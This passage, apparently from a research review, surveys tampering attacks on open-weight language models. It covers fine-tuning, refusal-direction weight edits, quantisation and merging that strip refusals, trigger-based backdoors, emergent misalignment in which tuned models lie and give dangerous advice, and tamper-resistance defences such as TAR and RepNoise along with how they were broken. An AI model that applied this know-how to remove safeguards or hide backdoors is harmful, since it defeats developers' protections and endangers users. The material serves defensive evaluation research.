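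The capability test used 560 questions, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points. A tenth of a 45% score is only 4.5 points, so some models that passed the limit may have lost more than a tenth of their capability. Choosing the best of 40 trials on the same test that supplies the final score also slightly inflates the attack's score. Neither problem could plausibly explain scores this high. A model's starting point matters more. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before tampering, so the attack accounts for less of its final 0.90 than it would in a model that began by refusing.

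### Why post-training helped in one family and not in another

Developers turn a raw pretrained model into an assistant by post-training it, which usually includes teaching it to refuse harmful requests. In the Qwen3 family, the assistants were harder to corrupt than the raw models. In the Llama-3 family, the assistants ended up more harmful than their raw versions, clearly at 1 billion parameters but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

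The components of the StrongREJECT score explain most of the difference. These are averages after malicious tampering, with specificity and convincingness on their original scale of 1 to 5:

| Model | Refused | Specificity | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, raw | 9% | 4.76 | 4.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 15% | 4.60 | 4.51 |
| Llama-3-8B, raw | 10% | 4.78 | 4.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, post-trained | 10% | 4.82 | 4.75 |

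The post-trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 overall and the raw version 0.84. If the post-trained model had refused only 9% of the time, the formula would give it about 0.81, so its refusals above that rate account for roughly 0.05 of the 0.08 gap and its poorer answers for the rest. In the larger Llama pair, the refusal rates are identical, and the assistant scores higher only because its answers are a little better. Raw Llama models tend to continue a request as if it were the start of a document. Post-training taught the assistants to answer requests, and they kept that skill after losing their refusals.

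Post-training can therefore make a model more resistant and also more useful to whoever overcomes the resistance. Hossain and colleagues do not know the details of Qwen's safety training, so it is unclear why the balance differs. The advantage is also small under the most effective attack, which is the one an attacker would look for. Under that attack, the post-trained Qwen3-4B reached 0.85 and the raw model 0.89.

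Larger models offered no more protection in a preliminary test. With a harmful adapter, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83. Under the strongest jailbreak style, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89.

### Refusals in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusals are fragile because safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

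$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_2, h_3, \ldots \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is the first token of the answer, $h_2$ the second, and so on. Training can make the product tiny by shrinking the first factor alone. Suppose it cuts that factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the other at 0.8. The probability of the harmful answer falls from 0.4 to 0.0008, but any reply that gets past the first token continues just as it would have before.

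The first few words of a reply strongly affect whether Llama-2 answers a harmful request. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to such requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but starting its replies with an apology cut the rate to 2.1%. When the chat model's replies were started with five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful text 42.1% of the time.

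Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example replies for training don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. When developers instead reward or penalise a model's own replies, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised for it.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly changed the model's answers, with the largest changes in the opening tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. When Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens, the share was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. When they trained on harmless summaries of conversations, the penalty lowered the share of harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.2%, and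 the model's summaries were almost as good.

This is strong evidence that the damage comes largely from changes to the opening tokens, at least in the two 7-billion-parameter models tested. The penalty is a safeguard only if the person doing the fine-tuning chooses to use it, as the paint manufacturer could. An attacker would leave it out.

Developers can extend the effect of safety training further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training material and found about three times as much total suppression of unsafe tokens across the reply. This made models harder to mislead with a harmful opening, but it does not show that their safety training would survive a change to the weights. Qi and colleagues used another method to extend Llama-2's refusals further into its replies. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke those refusals, although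 fine-tuning on harmless data reduced the model's safety less than it did without the method.

### A direction inside the model

Each layer of a model represents every token of text as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a consistent difference between two groups of points defines a direction in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction on which refusal largely depended.

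When the researchers cancelled the part of the activations that lay along this direction, the models answered requests that they normally refused, which shows that refusal depends on the direction. Adding the direction to the activations for harmless requests was enough to make the models refuse them. For example, one version of Google's Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

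Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the weights, with little apparent effect on other abilities. The edit involves no further training and no examples of harmful answers. A proof that an attacker needs a minimum number of training updates would therefore not cover this edit, however large the minimum.

The edit was less effective when a model also received its developer's default written instructions. On a test of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 70B complied with 4.4% when those instructions were present and 62.9% when they were absent. For Qwen 72B, the figures were 78.0% and 79.2%. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the instructions out, so the figures without them are the relevant ones here.

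Later work has found that refusal is too complicated to describe as a single direction. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) identified families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for refusing from one for the harmfulness of a request, and found that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different kinds, though steering a model along any of them had much the same effect. The finding that matters for persistence, that a small edit can remove most refusals, does not depend on there being only one direction.

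### The pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trace the fragility to the amounts of data involved. Pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training does. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, and ask what happens when someone adds a small amount of new data. Their theorem implies that the fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

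$$\Delta D_i \propto \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|},$$

where $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta D_i$ is the change in how far the model's outputs diverge from it. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the model drifts away from its safety training about 10,000 times as fast. Two springs joined end to end behave similarly: the same force stretches the weaker one further. Ji and colleagues call this property elasticity.

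To test this, the researchers saved copies of models at successive stages of fine-tuning. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although in the closest the errors were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The error may also have been lower because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

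In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe answers started out safest, but they deteriorated fastest and ended up less safe than the others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that more safety training moves a model further from its stable pretrained state, which strengthens the force pulling it back. Among three models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones also declined faster at first, as did models with more pretraining.

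If rebound holds generally, a developer cannot make refusals last just by adding more safety training of the same kind. But the evidence comes from small models, and the theorem is further from practice than the experiments because it assumes a particular statistical form for the data and treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets together, whereas an attacker fine-tunes after the developer has finished. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment.

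These explanations are compatible, because a model trained on a small amount of safety data might learn little more than how to begin a refusal, and that behavior might depend on a few internal directions. Only the experiment that protected the opening tokens changed the fine-tuning process itself, so it gives the best evidence about why fine-tuning removes refusals.

### Narrow training with broad effects

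Fine-tuning can also change behavior unrelated to the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational reasons.

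The original evaluation exaggerated the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the headline rate of 20% came from eight questions the researchers had chosen afterwards because they had produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, using 240 unfinished sentences. Because any fine-tuning may make a model behave worse, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. When completing a sentence about being betrayed by a trusted person, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

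The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run of two. Across all 13 models, larger models tended to show a stronger effect ($r = 0.67$). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a decline in all four models it tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, which fits this pattern. The earlier result in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fits it less well. Small models are a poor guide to the effect, because an experimenter who tested only 8-billion-parameter models could easily have concluded that it does not exist.

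Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models learned to write insecure code before their behavior changed more broadly. In five of the seven training runs that showed this broader change, stopping training early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that behaved better at a similar or lower training error. Both results could hold if avoiding the broader change requires a slightly worse fit to the training data.

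However, good behaviour on standard questions may be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code. Further training on as many as 10,000 harmless examples hid the problem in the same way. The "educational" training that had earlier seemed harmless also led to misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the questions contained cues from that training. Early stopping has a similar weakness in at least one model, Qwen3-235B, whose early-stopped version behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts.

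A modified model is harder to check because whoever retests it needs questions that resemble its fine-tuning data, and often only the person who did the fine-tuning has seen that data. Whoever fine-tunes a model can also hide the change deliberately. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give harmful answers only when a request contained a trigger. The share of harmful answers was 4.2% without the trigger, close to the original model's 1.8%, and 63.3% with it.

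### Rounding and merging weights

Many people who run models on laptops and phones use quantised copies, which save memory by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. This rounding is not meant to change the model's behaviour, but it alters every weight slightly. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and numerical format, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used one of two popular methods of rounding to four bits. Milder rounding, to five bits or more, changed refusal rates by less than three points.

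Rounding can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. Kadadekar, using different rounding methods and requests, found that refusals fell by more than 20 points in a Llama model of the same generation and size. In Kaya's tests, rounding made Qwen2.5-3B more harmful when Kaya forced it to begin with a compliant opening, and Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

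Kaya then altered the weights by random amounts of the same overall size as the rounding errors. The average effect was close to zero, but reversing the actual rounding errors reversed the change in behaviour. The outcome therefore depends on the particular errors, so a safety result for one quantised copy doesn't apply to another, even one with the same number of bits. An attacker can also exploit this, as Egashira and colleagues, cited in both papers, showed by building models that behave well at full precision and badly after rounding.

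Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Averaging two models that behave identically can produce a model that behaves differently. In the earlier example $f(x) = uvx$, the settings $u = v = 1$ and $u = 10$, $v = 0.1$ both output $x$, but their average, $u = 5.5$ and $v = 0.55$, outputs about $3x$. Tests of the two original models therefore cannot establish how the merged model behaves. TamperBench covers neither merging nor quantisation.

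### Compliance and real help

A high harm score does not mean that a model's answers are correct. After malicious tampering, the raw version of Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3-70B, averaged a harm score of 0.76. It refused about as rarely as the 8-billion-parameter version and lost points mainly because its answers were less specific and convincing. Because such a small model can score 0.76, the score cannot measure how much a competent attacker would gain.

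The results also depend on the grader. When Hossain and colleagues replaced their main grader with a smaller model trained for the task, the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.85 to 0.76. Kaya labelled a sample of Qwen2.5-3B's replies by hand and estimated that 38.3% of all its replies were harmful, compared with 21.1% according to the automated judge. Many of the disputed replies ended just as the model began to comply. Refusals disappear under every grader, so the constraint still fails, but these disagreements make small differences between models hard to interpret.

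Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest in TamperBench had 70 billion. The biggest open-weight models are several times larger. The results give no reason to think that these larger models' refusals would last longer, and their answers would probably be more useful. None of these experiments measured marginal risk, which would require comparing people who have an altered model with people who have only existing tools.

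## Experiments that train constraints to resist modification

Most of the models in those experiments had only ordinary safety training, which prepares a model for hostile prompts but not for changes to its weights. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many ways to prepare a model before release to resist tampering. If one of them worked, removing a constraint would no longer be easy, and the constraint might withstand attackers with substantial resources.

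### Anchoring and self-destruction

An attacker needs a model that answers harmful requests and is still capable. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sort fifteen defences by which of these conditions each is designed to prevent. Anchoring defences are designed to make training on harmful examples ineffective, so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Self-destruction defences let the harmful training succeed but make it ruin the model's other abilities.

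Both kinds work by adding terms to the loss, the error that training reduces. The ordinary part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) = L_s(\theta) + L_c(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L_s$ is its error on examples of refusing harmful requests, and $L_c$ is its error on ordinary tasks. Zloczower and colleagues find four templates for the rest.

A robust basin surrounds the released model with nearby versions that also refuse:

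$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the weights or activations, $\Delta$ is the set of changes the developer prepares for, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the extra capability term. Because of the maximum, training targets the most damaging change in the set. Vaccine (2024) trains a model to refuse while disturbing its activations. Suppose $\Delta$ contains every change to the weights up to a size $r$, and each of the attacker's updates moves the weights by at most $s$. The attacker then needs at least $r/s$ updates to leave the protected region, or a thousand if $r = 1$ and $s = 0.001$. But the attacker chooses $s$, and the region may have gaps because the developer can only approximate the maximum.

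Information removal tries to leave the attacker nothing to build on:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_h)$$

$L_h$ is the model's error in predicting harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training increase it. $R_{\text{purge}}$ measures how much usable structure remains in the model's activations on a set of harmful texts, $D_h$. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\alpha$ weight the two terms. *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, which pushes these activations towards random noise.

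A look-ahead defence rehearses the attack:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h)$$

SimAttack is a practice attack on a copy of the model, $\theta'$ is the copy's weights after the attack, and $R$ is a penalty on the result. The defence is a form of anchoring if the penalty is high when the attacked copy is harmful, as in TAR (described below), and a form of self-destruction if the penalty is high when the attacked copy can still hold an ordinary conversation.

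A coupling trap ties harmful progress directly to damage elsewhere:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c)$$

$D_c$ is a set of ordinary examples, and $L_{\text{couple}}$ is low when learning from $D_h$ makes the model worse on $D_c$. SEAM, a 2026 method, does this through gradients, which give the direction in which each error rises fastest. If $g_h$ is the gradient of $L_h$ and $g_c$ the gradient of $L_c$, one small attack update of size $\eta$ changes the capability error by about

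$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta \, g_h \cdot g_c.$$

SEAM trains the two gradients to point in opposing directions, which makes $g_h \cdot g_c$ negative, so $L_c$ rises whenever the attacker makes progress. The approximation is accurate only for small steps near the released weights.

Each template includes a guess about how far an attacker will move the weights, which internal features the attack will use, how long it will last, or how harmful and ordinary abilities will stay linked. Zloczower and colleagues point out that nothing ensures that this guess holds after the model is released.

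### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) reported far more resistance to tampering than earlier methods had achieved. The researchers used their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), mainly to stop attackers from accessing hazardous knowledge in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

TAR begins with a form of unlearning that pushes the model's activations on hazardous texts towards fixed random vectors. This step alone lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 27.3%, close to the 25% that guessing among four options would score. But fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 61.6% on average, so nearly all of TAR's resistance has to come from the next stage, which repeats three steps 750 times:

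1. *Simulated attack.* The developer copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 updates, usually on hazardous material.
2. *Penalty.* At several points along the attack, the developer tests how the copy predicts a separate batch of hazardous text. The penalty is lowest when the copy spreads its probability evenly over all possible tokens, which means that it has no idea what comes next.
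3. *Update.* The developer discards the copy and adjusts the original weights to reduce the penalty, while also preserving the model's ordinary abilities.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta); D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}}).$$

Here $a$ is a simulated attack, $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over such attacks, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the penalty, and $D_{\text{TR}}$ is the hazardous text used to compute it. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the sum of the model's prediction error on harmless text, $D_{\text{retain}}$, and a measure of how far its activations on that text have drifted. The two $\lambda$s balance safety against capability.

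Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the penalty would require tracing their influence through all 64 updates. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as if it added a fixed shift to the weights. The developer can then compute the gradient at the attacked copy and apply it directly to the original.

The strength of the protection depends heavily on the choice of penalty. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's error, as a 2023 method had done, the model learned to raise the error sharply in the first few updates, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding an even spread of probability across the vocabulary kept the error high throughout the simulated attack. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an even spread gives an error of $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$. In one attack of 1,000 updates on a TAR model, the error never fell below 7. On a model protected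 by an older unlearning method, the error took fewer than 20 updates to reach the range where hazardous knowledge usually returns.

Tamirisa and colleagues first tested TAR against 28 fine-tuning attacks, most lasting 1,000 updates and others 5,000. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons. The table gives average WMDP accuracy after the attacks for TAR and for RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous texts.

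| Subject | Undefended model | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 57.7% | 31.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.6% | 27.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 39.9% | 29.5% |

The biology version of TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.9%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that two attacks with low-rank adapters defeated it. TAR helped much less when they used it to protect refusals instead of knowledge. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

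### Repeating the developers' own tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran slightly varied versions of the developers' attacks on the released RepNoise and TAR models.

The RepNoise tests had always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three step sizes, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2 after the same attack. *Representation Noising*, the paper that introduced RepNoise, had already reported in an appendix that a stronger attack defeated the method and that the outcome depended heavily on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The defence survived three passes over the attack data with one seed but failed during the first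 pass with another.

Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from the original TAR paper, running each five times. According to that paper, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy on hazardous biology only to about 45%. In the repeated tests, the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%.

An attacker can make several runs and keep only the best one. If one run in five succeeds and each run costs \$20, a success costs \$100 on average. Ten runs produce at least one success with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. A defence that works four times out of five therefore makes the attack five times as expensive but does not prevent it.

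The attacks also succeeded more consistently with standard training software than with the developers' own code. Scores also depended on how the questions were asked. The first released TAR model scored close to chance when only its most probable answer letter was counted. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the normal chat format and read the full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A second version of TAR fixed this, but it was overcautious about harmless biology questions.

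Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR had stopped some attacks. The first few updates produced enormous gradients, which probably changed the weights so much that the model broke. Attacks that avoided this early instability recovered the knowledge steadily. If this explanation is right, TAR mostly disrupted a particular way of training, much as SpecDef does, and an attacker who understood the disruption could train in a way that avoided it.

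Tamirisa and colleagues later traced part of the discrepancy to a software fault that overrode their random seeds. As a result, the test attacks presented examples in orders already used in the model's training. After they corrected the fault, resistance to 500 updates was consistent, but resistance to 1,000 varied with the order of the examples. The final version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) therefore claims resistance to hundreds of updates instead of thousands.

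The final version of the TAR paper reports an average biology accuracy of 35.2% across 26 attacks. But six of the attacks raised accuracy above 50%, and the most successful reached 68%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. A constraint persists only if it withstands the best attack available, so TAR's constraint on biology does not persist at the attack budget tested.

### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

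RepNoise and TAR were both meant to remove harmful information from a model. Qi and colleagues found that the models could produce it again after training on unrelated material. Training on a hundred harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Training on texts that TAR was designed to leave alone restored much of the TAR model's knowledge of hazardous biology. The new training data didn't contain the harmful information, so it must have remained in the weights.

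Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this observation into a general test. Take the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should be no different, apart from chance variation in training, from what they would have been had the year been 1949. Formally,

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

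where $Y$ is the correct answer, treated as if it could have been otherwise, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They collected facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth, $V$. Retraining should not teach the model anything about $V$, but it can undo a general habit of withholding such facts. They summarise the result as

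$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}.$$

For facts that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with each of three unlearning methods, including RMU, which Tamirisa and colleagues had used for comparison. Even when RMU was strong enough to severely damage the model's other abilities, accuracy on the supposedly forgotten years was still high after retraining. Deeb and Roger also tested a RepNoise model and recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning the original.

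The result was different for birthdays that Deeb and Roger had invented and taught to the model by fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate, and therefore the accuracy, was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so there was little sign of hidden knowledge. Many tests of unlearning teach a model invented facts and then erase them. Such tests may overstate how well a method works, because recently fine-tuned facts may be much easier to remove than facts from pretraining.

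A high recovery rate shows that knowledge is still in the weights, but a low one does not prove it is gone. Each hidden fact could be stored in a different place, in which case retraining on some facts would not recover the others. Deeb and Roger tested a moderately difficult case, a model trained to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. The test also needs separate facts, so it can't easily show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

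### Wider searches and longer attacks

Qi and colleagues deliberately used only the kinds of attack that the developers claimed their defences could withstand. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ran their full search for harmful settings on five defended Llama models released by other researchers. They also built 21 defended models by applying seven published defences to each of three models.

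The defences mostly failed. After malicious tampering, average harm scores with Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD were within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, about chance level, since most questions have ten options, but tampering still raised those models' average harm scores to 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and made no difference on the other two.

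The TAR model released by TAR's own developers did somewhat better, with a worst-case harm score 0.12 below that of the undefended model. But before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of the loss came from not following the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues tuned two of the defences separately for each model, because default settings might have put them at a disadvantage. Full-strength fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter still produced harm scores of at least 0.82.

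Zloczower and colleagues used a simple attack and ran it for longer. They applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each combination at three step sizes, for 72 runs in all. Each run trained on the same 9,000 harmful examples three times, for a total of 3,375 updates, and they measured harm and capability at 21 points during the run. Researchers who study deceptive inputs to image classifiers have long recommended a similar check, because almost any realistic attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

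All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. The StrongREJECT harm score rose by 0.372 on average, and by between 0.022 and 0.520 in individual runs. In most runs, the rise came during the first pass through the examples, after about as much training as the undefended model needed. On Llama-3.1-8B at the largest step size, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. Some attacked models also became more capable. The harm score of Vaccine's Llama-2 model rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its score on general questions rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

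An increase of 0.022 hardly counts as a defeat, so the unanimous result is weaker than it sounds. The clearest exception was VAA, a robust-basin method, on Zephyr-7B, where the harm score never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three step sizes. But the defended Zephyr began at 42.5% on general questions, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one, and ended at 37.8% at the largest step size. The constraint may really have persisted through up to 3,375 updates of one kind of attack, but in a much weaker model than the developer started with.

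In other runs, the attacker gained harmful answers but lost capability. VAA's Qwen3 model peaked at a harm score of 0.363 and finished at 0.241, while its capability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, leaving it of little use. CTRAP, a look-ahead defence that aims to make the model self-destruct, was less effective on Zephyr. Harm rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while capability fell from 57.4% to 50.1%. This relative loss of nearly 13% is slightly more than TamperBench's one-tenth limit, but too small to deter most attackers.

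Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, with one set of harmful examples. They tested no information-removal defence, a gap that the work on RepNoise partly fills. Their harm scores cannot be compared directly with those in TamperBench, because the two studies used different requests and graders. These limitations do not weaken the comparison with undefended models under the same attack, where the defences look worst.

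Newer defences have begun to address the dependence on chance. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) compares BECON, a new defence, with RepNoise under two attacks, using three random seeds. Under one attack, the average harmful scores were almost equal, at 32.7 for RepNoise and 33.4 for BECON, where lower is better. But RepNoise's scores ranged from 9.6 to 46.2, while BECON's ranged only from 32.9 to 34.3. BECON is preferable despite its slightly higher average, because a developer who can release a model only once needs the worst outcome to be tolerable. BECON's developers produced these figures themselves, as TAR's developers did for the first TAR results.

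### The defender moves once

A developer has to choose a defence before releasing a model. Attackers can then experiment on the defended weights, often with a paper explaining how the defence works, and choose the most damaging attack, including one the developer never tested. They can also use attacks that involve no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reported in 2026 that some safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning fail without any fine-tuning.

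Simulating longer attacks during training does help. TAR's resistance lasted longer as Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 updates to 64. But they had to run a simulated attack in each of the 750 training rounds, about 48,000 simulated updates in total, to get a defence that consistently resisted 500 real ones. An attacker who hasn't succeeded after 500 updates can continue to 1,000 or 5,000, and has to do this only once.

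Developers can also train a model to resist a particular attack after discovering it. When Tamirisa and colleagues added one troublesome type of attack to those TAR simulates in training, the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions after such attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. But this repair applies only to later releases, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that a broken defence can't be fixed in copies people have already downloaded.

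A defense can still work even though the attacker chooses an attack after it is in place, if the most effective attack requires more resources than anyone is prepared to use.

### What delay is worth

The defenders' best reply is therefore that a safeguard doesn't have to last forever. Qi and colleagues accept that the defences they broke may still make attacks harder in some cases. They compare this to certifying safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent rating for a model would specify the kinds of modification ($\mathcal{A}$ in the definition of persistence) and the budget ($B$) it can withstand.

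Each safe has to be broken into separately, but once the first capable attacker removes a model's constraints and shares the modified copy, nobody else has to repeat the work.

The best measure of what a defence adds is $\kappa$, the factor by which it multiplies the attacker's lowest cost, including failed runs. To estimate it, evaluators would have to attack the defended and undefended models with many methods, record harm and capability as spending increases, and find the cheapest way to get a model that is both harmful and capable. The curves that Zloczower and colleagues plot are a step towards this, but they cover only one attack. Even a respectable $\kappa$ may achieve little if the undefended model is cheap to attack. If removing that model's constraints costs \$20, a defence with $\kappa = 10$ raises the cost to \$200, which might deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group.

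Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a score that takes in the whole attack instead of only its end. They point out that a model that stays safe for 400 updates before collapsing is more resistant than one that fails at 50, even if both finish in the same state. Their tamper resistance integral is

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\, C(t)\, dt,$$

where $S(t)$ is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong after $t$ updates, $C(t)$ is its average accuracy on three general tests, and $T$ is the length of the attack, 500 updates in their experiments. They take measurements every 100 updates. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they are presumably averages over the attack, with the integral divided by $T$.

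Multiplying safety and capability at each moment, then integrating over the attack, gives a model no credit for having them at different times. If a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then perfectly capable but unsafe for the second half, its average safety and average capability are both 0.5. The product of those averages is 0.25, but the integral is zero because either safety or capability is zero at every moment.

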